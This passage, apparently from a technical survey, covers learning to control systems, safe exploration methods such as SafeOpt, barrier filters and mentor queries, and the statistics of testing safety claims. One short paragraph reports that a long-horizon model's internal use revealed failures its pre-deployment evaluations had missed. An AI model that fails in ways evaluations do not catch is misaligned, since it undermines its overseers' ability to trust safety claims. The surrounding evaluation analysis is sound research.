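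Control theorists call this problem dual control, a name from Feldbaum's work in 1960. An input has to steer the system and also reveal how the system responds, and the best input for one purpose is usually not the best for the other. The agent with the weak motor has to try a gain other than the one that looks best to find out that a better one exists.

A simple way to do so is to add random noise to each input. Noise with variance s² costs about s² per step, and after t steps it reduces the squared estimation error to about 1/(s²t). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret over T steps is

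$$Ts^2+\frac{1}{s^2}$$

which is smallest when s² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For 10,000 steps, the best noise variance is 0.01 and the regret is 200. With a variance ten times larger or ten times smaller, the regret is 1,010.

Mania and colleagues showed that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves regret of order √T. Simchowitz and Foster then worked out how regret depends on the size of the system. With d_x state variables and d_u inputs, the best possible regret grows as

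$$\sqrt{d_u^2\,d_x\,T}$$

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the system. An agent achieves this if it re-estimates A and B each time the length of its training period doubles.

So for linear systems, random noise explores about as well as any sophisticated strategy. This is not true of decision processes in general, as the 20-step lock showed.

The result also requires a linear system, a known cost function, and random noise that disturbs every state. The algorithm must start with a gain that already stabilises the true system, and finding such a gain was the whole difficulty for the system with an unknown sign.

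### Long chains and the controllability index

The formula for regret grows slowly with the number of states, but it leaves out constants that depend on the system. These constants can be enormous if the system is under-actuated, meaning that it has fewer inputs than states. Suppose a motor moves the last cart in a connected row, and each cart passes on half of the motion it receives. Each additional cart then halves the signal that reaches the front. The number of samples needed to detect a signal grows with the inverse square of its size, so each additional cart quadruples that number.

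Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that no method of estimation can avoid this kind of growth. They studied a class of systems with n states that includes weakly coupled chains. To estimate A to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ, every algorithm needs at least

$$\frac{4^{\,n-3}}{3\epsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples for some system in the class. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 2.5 million samples for 10 states and 2.6 trillion for 20. The theorem limits the energy of the inputs. An agent could get by with fewer samples if it used stronger inputs, but their energy would have to grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

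The number of states matters less than how far the inputs are from the states they have to reach. Control theorists measure this distance with the controllability index, which is the smallest k for which the matrix

$$\big[\,B\;\;AB\;\;\cdots\;\;A^{k-1}B\,\big]$$

has rank n. The columns of B are the directions in which an input can move the state immediately, those of AB are the directions in which it can move the state one step later, and so on. The index is therefore the number of steps the inputs need before they can move the state in every direction. It is n for a chain with one motor at the end, and 1 if every state has its own motor.

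Tsiamis and Pappas proved that the number of samples needed grows at most exponentially with the index, rather than with the number of states, provided that the system isn't too close to being uncontrollable. The index here also counts random noise as an input, since noise reveals how the system responds too. In their simulations of a chain, the number of samples seemed to grow exponentially with the chain's length, whether inputs entered only at the end or also halfway along. With an input at every second state, the index was 2 and the growth looked polynomial. Adding motors may therefore make a system much easier to learn.

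These results concern estimating A, and an agent doesn't always need to know all of A to control the system. However, *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, by Tsiamis and colleagues, proves that finding a stabilising gain can also take exponentially many samples. It also proves that regret can grow as √T multiplied by a factor exponential in the number of states, so the exponential factor remains even over long runs.

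Error amplification, like weak coupling, can make a system hard to learn to control. The survey describes a chain of integrators that amplifies errors. Each state in the chain adds up the values of the next one, as position adds up velocity. When the agent also has to rule out small couplings between the chain and a separate, simple system, its regret is at least of order 2ⁿ√T, where n is the total number of states.

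Even a controllability index of 1 doesn't guarantee an easy start if deviations can grow exponentially, a case that the upper bounds of Tsiamis and his co-authors exclude. *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) gives a noiseless example in which the inputs can move every state within one step. A controller that knew A could cancel the dynamics and have constant regret, but any algorithm that has to learn A while controlling the system will, with high probability, incur a cost that grows exponentially with the number of states. If deviations double at every step and the agent needs 20 steps to learn how 20 states respond, the deviations will have grown a million-fold by then.

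### Nearly identical systems with no gain in common

The chains were hard to learn to control because they were hard to estimate. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines whether stabilisation can be hard even when estimation is easy. It assumes that noise disturbs every state, which rules out the faint signals that made the chains hard to estimate.

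They constructed two systems with the same A. In both, the first state is unstable and grows by a factor r at each step without control. The input enters at the far end of a chain and reaches the first state through n links, each of strength v. In one of the systems, the input also has a tiny direct effect m on the first state. Zeng and colleagues proved that no linear gain stabilises both systems if

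$$m=2\Big(\frac{2v}{r-1}\Big)^n$$

where v is less than (r − 1)/2. With r = 3, v = 0.5 and n = 10, m is only about 0.002.

Such a small difference matters because the gain has to be huge. To control the first state through ten weak links, the agent must multiply that state's deviation by more than a million when it computes the input. With an input that large, an error of 0.002 in its effect is significant. A robust controller can normally handle two systems with such similar parameters, but here no single gain works for both.

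The agent therefore has to tell the systems apart using data that barely differ between them. If the noise in each state and the input have the same variance, and the allowed failure probability is 1%, the theorem shows that the agent needs at least 1.8 million samples for n = 10 and 1.9 trillion for n = 20. These samples come from one continuous run in which the first state triples at every step unless the agent controls it, so a real machine would hit its limits long before the agent had enough data.

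Zeng and colleagues also ran simulations in which the direct effect was the only unknown parameter, so estimating it was an ordinary regression problem. The number of samples that certainty equivalence needed to stabilise the system in 90% of runs still grew exponentially with the number of states. The estimates quickly became accurate by any normal standard, but the accuracy needed for control increased even faster. An operator therefore can't conclude from a low prediction error that a model is good enough for controlling the system.

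### From linear systems to neural policies

The lower bounds on estimation and regret apply to every algorithm, including those that train neural networks, and to any larger class of systems that contains the hard linear ones. Those hard systems are enough to refute a claim that a training method can learn to control any physical system from a modest amount of data. They don't show that a particular robot is hard to control, because its joints may be strongly coupled and its motors well placed.

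The result about systems with no gain in common is narrower, because it applies only to algorithms that end by choosing one fixed linear gain. A neural policy with memory can change its behaviour as evidence arrives, like the agent that tried one sign and then switched. But memory helps only if the evidence arrives before the deviation becomes too large to correct.

The robot that learned Atari games with a joystick was sensitive to small differences between learning and deployment conditions. But the results don't rule out a single policy that could have handled both, so the cause may have been the training rather than the kind of conflict that Zeng and colleagues describe.

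The favourable results are much harder to transfer to nonlinear systems. In a linear system, the same A and B apply everywhere, so data from small deviations also predict what happens after large ones. But data from driving a car on dry asphalt don't predict how it will handle on ice. The guarantee that the extra cost shrinks with ε² also requires the best policy to change smoothly with the model, and contact with a wall or the floor can make it change abruptly. An engineer can use a linear approximation near a steady state such as level flight, but the guarantee applies only while the system stays close to that state.

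Many neural policies don't use an estimated model. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly, in the direction that appears to reduce its cost. The survey by Tsiamis and colleagues reports that for linear quadratic control, exact gradient descent finds the best gain if it starts from one that stabilises the system. However, Tu and Recht found that in a simplified version of the problem, a standard policy-gradient method needs more samples than certainty equivalence, by a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. Training a neural policy this way loses the advantage of a model even where a simple model would be correct.

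The conflict between controlling a system and learning about it doesn't depend on the system being linear. For example, a delivery robot that brakes gently all day collects almost no evidence about whether it could still make an emergency stop.

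## Can an agent explore safely before it knows what is dangerous?

A delivery robot that has only braked gently can brake hard to find out whether it could make an emergency stop, but if the floor is slippery, the test may end in a crash. An agent learns efficiently by seeking out unfamiliar situations, where the data are the most informative, but safety requires avoiding them because the agent can't rule out harm there. An optimistic robot would soon brake hard, while a pessimistic one might never do so.

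The conflict is serious when mistakes are permanent. An agent can learn the combination of the 20-step lock in at most 21 episodes, because a jammed lock works again in the next episode. If a wrong button jammed the lock permanently, the agent would have only one attempt, with about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it.

### Heaven or Hell

The simplest version of the problem has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent that picks the first action with probability p succeeds with probability p if that action is the good one and 1 − p if it is the bad one, so no rule can guarantee better than even odds. More generally, an agent without prior knowledge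 may miss the best action if it ignores an untried one, but risks a permanent loss if it tries it.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs reset the agent after every episode, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that measure, a car that has driven off a cliff is acting optimally, because no action could help it.

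Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this lenient standard is dangerous. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the value of its policy eventually approaches the best value achievable from its current position. They also assume the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to get near-maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has recurring opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

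The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything. Suppose it tried some sequence of actions n times and then never again. Another environment could be identical to the true one so far but give maximal rewards forever after try n + 1. The agent has no evidence against that environment and must become optimal there too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every further try. If each try carries a 1% chance of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

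The theorem doesn't give a time limit, so it doesn't show that a robot will come to harm within its working life. Its second alternative can also be harmless. For example, a chess program can't destroy itself by choosing moves, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter don't regard it as incapacitated.

An agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up the guarantee of eventual optimality. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the reward never becoming 1 and 1/4 to it being 1 from the start, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 falls to 1/103. Another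 try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a higher reward, but its decision is reasonable given its prior. The rest of this section covers what an agent must know, or whom it must ask, to make such decisions safely.

### Growing a safe region

One useful kind of prior knowledge is a safe starting point, together with a limit on how fast things can change. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses both to tune a controller's settings. For example, suppose that a brake setting of 3 stops the robot with 5 metres to spare, and that changing the setting by 1 changes the stopping distance by at most 2 metres. Every setting from 0.5 to 5.5 is then safe to try. If a test at 5 leaves 4 metres to spare, the agent can go as high as 7. (Real measurements are noisy, so the agent uses the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the measured margin.)

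If the assumed limit is too small, the method can cause an accident. For example, if the stopping distance can actually change by 4 metres per unit, a setting of 5.5 could make the robot stop 5 metres too late.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, expand a safe region of states rather than of settings. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the policy always returns to its goal without leaving the set. An agent can experiment inside this region as long as each experiment also ends inside it, because the policy can then bring it back. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had described how to learn such a region from experiments. The 2017 method also improves the policy during learning, which can enlarge the region.

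They test whether a region is safe with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from a state with v ≤ c makes v smaller, the system stays within that set and eventually reaches the goal. The agent doesn't know the true dynamics, so it uses a Gaussian process that predicts the next state as μ with uncertainty σ. It checks a grid of states for the condition

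$$v\big(\mu(x,u)\big)+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u)\;<\;v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

The left side is the highest plausible value of v after action u in state x. L_v is the steepest slope of v, and β sets how many multiples of σ to allow for. On the right, τ is the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and L_Δv limits how much the change in v can differ between nearby states. Suppose v is 10 now, its predicted next value is 8, L_v is 1, β is 2 and the grid term is 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the left side is 9 and the right side is 9.5, so the state passes. With σ = 1, the left side rises to 10, so the state fails until the agent has more data.

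To collect those data, the agent considers only actions that would keep it inside the region even in the worst case within the confidence interval. Among these, it picks the one with the widest interval. Uncertainty therefore determines both where the agent explores within the region and where the region ends. As measurements shrink σ, more states pass the test and the region grows.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays in the true region of attraction throughout learning. After a finite number of measurements, it also finds a region at least as large as the one a learner would find if it knew the effect of each safe action on v to within a chosen accuracy. But these results require a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics without random disturbances, and confidence intervals that contain the true values everywhere at once. A patch of ice violates the smoothness assumption if the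 dynamics change abruptly at its edge. If σ or β is too small, the agent may classify a state as safe when the policy can't bring it back from there.

Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretically valid intervals too cautious and set β to 2, so their guarantee holds for each state separately but not for all states together. If each check had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 100 checks would include at least one error with probability 87%. Errors at neighbouring states are far from independent, so the real risk is probably much lower, but the proof no longer gives an upper limit on it. In their pendulum-balancing simulation, the agent started with a model that had the wrong mass and no friction. It trained a small neural network policy, and the pendulum never fell.

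The grid makes the method hard to scale. With 100 grid points per dimension, a pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 points, while six state variables need a trillion.

### Filtering actions through a model

A designer who has an approximate model and knows which states are unsafe can check each action before the agent takes it. A common tool is a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For decisions at separate time steps, the usual condition is

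$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

with α between 0 and 1. If h starts positive and the condition always holds, h can shrink towards zero but can't become negative. A filter lets the policy's action through if it meets the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier function doesn't require progress towards a goal, so the policy can do anything it likes within the safe set.

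For example, let h be a slow robot's distance from a wall, and let α be 0.2. From 2 metres away, the robot may advance 0.4 metres. If the model's prediction can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the filter has to subtract that error and allow only 0.3. The robot then stays safe at every step, as long as an acceptable action always exists. (For a fast robot, h has to include the braking distance.) But if the robot can slide 0.6 metres further than predicted and the filter subtracts only 0.1, it can hit the wall from half a metre away. The agent gets no warning that 0.1 is too small, because it sees no slide of that size until it reaches the slippery floor.

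A designer can also check a whole policy before running it. *Safe Model Based Policy Search* (Polymenakos, 2020) uses a Gaussian process to predict where a policy will take the system, and runs the policy only if the predicted probability of staying within the constraints is high enough. In a test with two cars at a junction, the threshold was 90%. In one training run, the algorithm hadn't found an acceptable policy after 20 rounds of optimisation, so the cars never moved and the agent collected no data that might have made its model less uncertain.

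A 90% safety threshold can still allow a high risk of collision over a whole training run. Polymenakos allowed up to 15 interactions per run. If each carried the full permitted risk of 10%, the chance of at least one collision would be 79%.

The accuracy of the predicted probability also depends on the accuracy of the model. Polymenakos relies on the Gaussian process's variance and doesn't bound the model's error. Moment matching, a standard shortcut, adds another error because it replaces the predicted distribution of states at each step with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. In one of his examples, only paths that start within 1 of the target settle to it. As the initial uncertainty grew, more paths failed to settle, but the moment-matching prediction did not account for them. He derived bounds that do, but they take more computation.

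### Limits on average cost

The methods so far need a model, or at least a safe region. A constrained Markov decision process requires less knowledge. The designer adds a cost C for undesirable events, such as touching a hazard, and a budget χ. The agent then maximises its expected return subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\chi$$

This limits the average cost over episodes, not the cost of any particular episode. Without discounting, a policy whose cost is 0 in 95% of episodes and 100 in the other 5% meets a budget of 5. Only a budget of zero rules out all costly episodes.

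Deep agents usually learn to meet the constraint by trial and error. They subtract λ times the predicted cost from the predicted reward, and raise λ only after the observed average cost exceeds the budget. Some algorithms satisfy unknown constraints throughout learning, but *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that two of them require a strictly safe policy known from the start, periodic resets and costs that the agent can observe.

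The predicted cost comes from a safety critic, a value network trained on costs instead of rewards. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action, training favors that action, just as it would if the reward were overestimated. A conservative safety critic guards against this by raising its estimates. But if it predicts high costs for almost everything, its estimates no longer distinguish hazards from unfamiliar but harmless places, and the policy stops improving.

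Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, tried to apply this caution only where the critic is uncertain. Their Uncertain Safety Critic gives each recorded state and action a score u for how strongly that example could shift the network's parameters. The weight on the conservative part of the training objective is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average. An example with u = 0.01 and a below-average predicted cost gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with u = 9 and an above-average cost gets about 4.6.

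A further step, called refinement, reduces the critic's uncertainty. It takes the most uncertain examples and trains the critic towards a weighted average of the costs of nearby examples with low uncertainty, with closer examples given more weight. If one neighbour has a cost of 0 at distance 1 and another has a cost of 4 at distance 3, the target is 1. This helps if costs vary smoothly, but it adds no new observations. If a narrow hazard lies between two safe neighbours, averaging can train the critic to rate the hazard as safe.

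If the predicted cost of its chosen action is too high, the agent looks for alternatives. If none has a low enough predicted cost, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost it has found. Because the agent always acts, nothing guarantees that any single step is safe.

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations. That figure matches the result on one task, CarButton1, where average cost fell from 9.50 with DDPG, a standard agent with no safety mechanism, to 6.02 with their method. The conservative critic did slightly better on that task, at 5.57. The table gives average costs per episode on all six simulated tasks.

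| Task | Budget | DDPG, in training | Conservative critic, in training | Uncertain critic, in training | Uncertain critic, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 20.30 |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.02 | 15.90 |
| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 13.60 |
| FetchReach | 5 | 8.19 | 3.91 | 3.20 | 2.45 |
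| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The new agent had fewer violations, but its average cost still exceeded the budget on four of the six tasks during training, and on the same four afterwards. The post-training figures come from only ten runs per task and vary widely, but an average of 20.3 against a budget of 5 is hard to attribute to chance.

The method's advantage is that its agents still completed the task in all ten runs on each of the five tasks that have a goal to reach. One competing method had zero cost on both button tasks because it hardly did anything, and it never pressed the right button. Bethell and colleagues (2026) later presented a short version of the work at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents.

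They also describe the critic's uncertainty as well calibrated, because its errors were mostly larger where its uncertainty was higher. That is evidence that the uncertainties are ranked well, but not that they are the right size. If they are too small in a dangerous place, the critic gets little conservative correction where correction matters most.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it by asking someone who knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these probabilities over all T steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

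A mentor alone isn't enough. They proved that in the worst case, if the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps, its chance of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it will be wrong on about 450,000 steps. Even if each wrong action has only a 0.0025% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 0.001%.

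The positive result needs two more assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, and advice must carry over between similar situations:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

Here μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, and π^m is the mentor's policy. The inequality means that following the mentor's advice for s′ in situation s lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between s and s′.

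The agent predicts what the mentor would do and checks whether the mentor has given that advice in a similar situation. If not, it asks. Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and asking limits the risk each one adds. For example, if the agent departs from the mentor 100 times and each departure adds at most 0.001% to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.1%. As the number of steps T grows, both the total added risk and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

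Plaut and colleagues extended this in 2025 to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. They proved that the agent's average shortfall per step, relative to the mentor starting from the same state, approaches zero.

The mentor may have to be very patient. Leaving out constants, the fraction of steps on which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to

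$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}$$

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With one dimension and a million steps, this is about 3%. With ten dimensions it is 53%, and it would take 10⁴⁴ steps to reach 1%. These are upper limits from a worst-case proof, so a real agent might need far less help.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be reckless too. It also depends on a measure of distance that reflects danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres would carry very different risks. An agent that treated them as similar wouldn't ask the mentor, a mistake similar to underestimating its uncertainty.

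Cohen, Catt and Hutter also designed Mentee, an agent that learns from a mentor. It hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. It can outperform the mentor because it plans with what it has learned about the environment instead of only copying. But it has to weigh every computable environment, so designers can only approximate it.

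They prefer a mentor who acts to one who only vetoes dangerous actions, because a mentor may not recognise every danger. A pilot who has never flown some strange and deadly sequence of manoeuvres might not realise it is deadly when an agent proposes it.

### Learning on real machines

Much of the evidence above comes from proofs and simulations, but SafeOpt has also worked on hardware. In 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used this kind of method to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. Each setting the method tests is safe with high probability. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged a year later that the resulting policies suit only one task and that someone has to reset the system between trials.

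The robots that learned physical tasks in 2026 had simpler protection and did not have to discover dangers for themselves. The Atari-playing robot had its fixed rule against overloading the motors, and the robots that handled objects had an operator standing by. Dropping an object was also acceptable, because it could be picked up again.

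## How much testing does a claim of safety need?

A policy that caused no accidents while it was learning may still fail in use. The most direct way to find out how often it fails is to run it many times and count. Suppose a delivery robot's policy no longer changes, and each trip ends in a collision with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other trips. The chance of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. If some value of p makes this chance smaller than 5%, a clean record is strong evidence against that value. The largest p that a clean record doesn't rule out satisfies

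$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a robot completes n trips without a collision, we can claim with 95% confidence that it collides on at most about 3/n of trips. Claiming a rate of at most 1% therefore requires 300 collision-free trips, and claiming at most one in a million requires three million, which would take one robot 57 years at ten minutes per trip. If one collision occurs in the n trips, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the 1% claim requires about 470 trips.

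A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If every collision probability p from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test, then after 300 clean trips the chance of at least one collision in the next 300 is about 50%. If the 130 million miles of self-driving before the first driver's death had been independent trials, they would have supported an upper limit on the death rate of only one per 43 million miles.

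### When the episodes are not a fair sample

The rule of three applies only to independent episodes, and a policy's episodes often resemble one another. Suppose the 300 trips covered ten routes, 30 times each, and whether the robot collides depends only on the route. The operator then has only ten independent samples, which raises the limit from 1% to 26%.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports results from running each model six times on each task. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, six runs on one task give only about as much information about the overall success rate as 1.4 runs on separate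 tasks.

Deployment can also differ from the test. If 2% of real trips involve a situation that the test never included, the robot could fail on all of them. The upper limit on its failure rate is then about 3% after 300 test trips without a failure, and more test trips of the same kind can't bring it below 2%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem with a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

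Finally, each retraining produces a new policy, so the count of clean episodes starts again at zero. A developer who updates a policy every week and wants to support a claim that its failure rate is below one in a million each time would have to run about five test episodes per second.

Testing many versions of a policy and releasing one that passes also makes a false pass more likely. A policy that fails on 1% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing a 300-episode test without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. This is maximisation bias again, because the developer selects a policy for its lucky test result. Requiring about 600 episodes without a failure from each policy reduces the chance that any of the 20 passes to 5%.

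### Judging a new policy from old data

Old records can still be useful after retraining if the new policy often takes the same actions as the old one. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's return by giving each recorded episode an importance weight:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the old policy that produced the data. The estimate is the average over episodes of each return multiplied by its weight. For example, if the old policy turns left with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.8, a one-step episode has weight 1.6 if the turn was left and 0.4 if it was right. The method needs no model of the environment, because the transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. But the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

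The weights average 1, but they vary more as the horizon grows. Suppose that at every step the old policy picks between two actions with equal probability, while the new one picks the first action 65.8% of the time. The average squared weight for one step is then about 1.1. These averages multiply across steps, so over 100 steps the average squared weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000. As a rough guide, 14,000 old episodes then give as much information as one new episode. With 200 steps, it takes about 190 million old episodes.

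A typical old episode, in which each action occurs 50 times, has a weight of only 0.005. The average weight is 1 because a few episodes have enormous weights, but a small dataset will probably contain none of them, so the estimate is usually too low. An underestimate is cautious if the quantity is a return that can't be negative, but if it is a failure rate, the policy looks safer than it is.

An operator deciding whether to deploy the new policy needs to know how wrong the estimate could be. High-confidence off-policy evaluation, which Thomas and colleagues developed in 2015, puts a limit on the new policy's return that holds with a chosen probability. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a simple version based on Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in an average of n episodes is at most

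$$b\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where b is the range of values that one weighted episode can take. If an episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, 185 new episodes are enough to estimate the success rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. In the 100-step example, a single weight can be almost 10¹², so the same guarantee from old data takes about 10²⁶ episodes.

Thomas and colleagues used more sophisticated bounds, but *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) warns that bounds based on importance weights can still be very loose. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) offers one that depends on the second moment of the weights, d₂, instead of their largest possible value. For returns between 0 and 1, the new policy's expected return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the estimate minus

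$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{d_2}{n}}$$

In the example, this lower limit is within 0.1 of the estimate after about 26 million old episodes. That is far fewer than 10²⁶, but it is still a lot of data for judging one small change to a policy.

Because strict limits are usually too pessimistic, practitioners often treat the error as normally distributed and estimate its variance from the data. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* criticizes this approach because the variance estimate relies on the same importance weights and adds uncertainty of its own. In the 100-step example, if the dataset contained none of the enormous weights, the estimates of both the return and its variance would be too small.

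### Trading variance for bias

Some estimators reduce random error by introducing a systematic one. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) analyses a correction for single decisions that adds a constant λ to the old policy's probability, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. If the new policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the old one with probability 0.01, the ordinary weight is 90. With λ = 0.05, it is 15. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it downwards, which again makes the policy look safer than it is when the estimate is of a failure rate.

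The doubly robust method reduces variance without adding bias, as long as the old policy's probabilities are known. It starts from a learned value function and uses the weights only to correct that function's errors. Suppose the learned function predicts a reward of 50 for a one-step episode, the actual reward is 52, and the weight is 3. Ordinary weighting counts the episode as 3 × 52 = 156, while the doubly robust method counts it as 50 + 3 × 2 = 56. If the value function is poor, the corrections are large and most of the variance remains.

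*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation* bounds a policy's return without using importance weights. It considers every value function in a chosen family that is consistent with the recorded transitions under the Bellman equation, up to statistical error, and reports the highest and lowest returns among them. These bounds are valid only if the family contains the true value function, which a designer can seldom check.

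An operator may want a range for the next episode's return as well as the average. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) constructs such a range from weighted records. If the weights are exact, a 90% range contains the return at least 90% of the time. If the weights are estimated, the guarantee falls by the error the estimates introduce, and in practice the operator doesn't know the size of that error. An error of 0.15, for example, would leave a guarantee of 75%.

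All these methods work best when the new policy stays close to the recorded behavior, which pessimistic training on a fixed dataset encourages. None of them can provide evidence about a failure that the old policy's data contains no sign of.

### Looking for rare failures

Importance weights are much more useful when testers can choose how to collect the data. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (2023) uses old data to design a data-collecting policy for evaluating a fixed target policy. In a simulator, testers can also make dangerous conditions more common.

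Suppose the robot collides only when the floor is wet, a sensor drops out and a person steps into its path. Each has an independent 1% chance per trip, so the collision rate is one in a million. Measuring that rate to within about 10% by ordinary simulation takes around 100 million trips. If the testers instead give each condition a 50% chance, one trip in eight ends in a collision. They then weight each collision by (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million, so the weighted average is still one in a million. This method needs only about 700 trips for the same precision.

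The saving depends on knowing what causes failures. Suppose the robot also drives into glass doors, which it meets on one trip in 10,000, and the testers didn't think to make them more common in the test. A test of 700 trips has only a 7% chance of including a glass door, so the testers will usually report a collision rate of about one in a million when the true rate is a hundred times higher.

Adaptive stress testing automates the search for such causes. A second agent controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor noise and the movements of pedestrians, and learns by reinforcement learning to make the tested policy fail. Its reward favours failures and penalises unlikely disturbances, typically by adding up the logarithms of their probabilities. A failure that requires one disturbance with probability 1/10,000 should therefore receive a higher reward than one that requires three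 with probability 1/100 each.

A search that finds a failure gives the developer an example to study, but not a failure rate, because the searching agent chose the conditions. The example may also depend on an error in the simulator. A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. The rule of three doesn't apply, however many episodes the search took, because those episodes aren't a random sample of deployment. The searching agent may also have failed to learn. If a failure requires 20 exact choices in a row and nothing indicates partial progress, the search is as hard as finding the one prize among a million end states.

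Testers can check their search by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. Finding nine out of ten would be good evidence that the search can find similar faults, but the planted faults may be easier to find than the real ones.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements of language-model agents have many of these sampling problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The result measures capability, so it can support a claim that a model isn't yet able to do something dangerous, but not a claim that the model will behave well.

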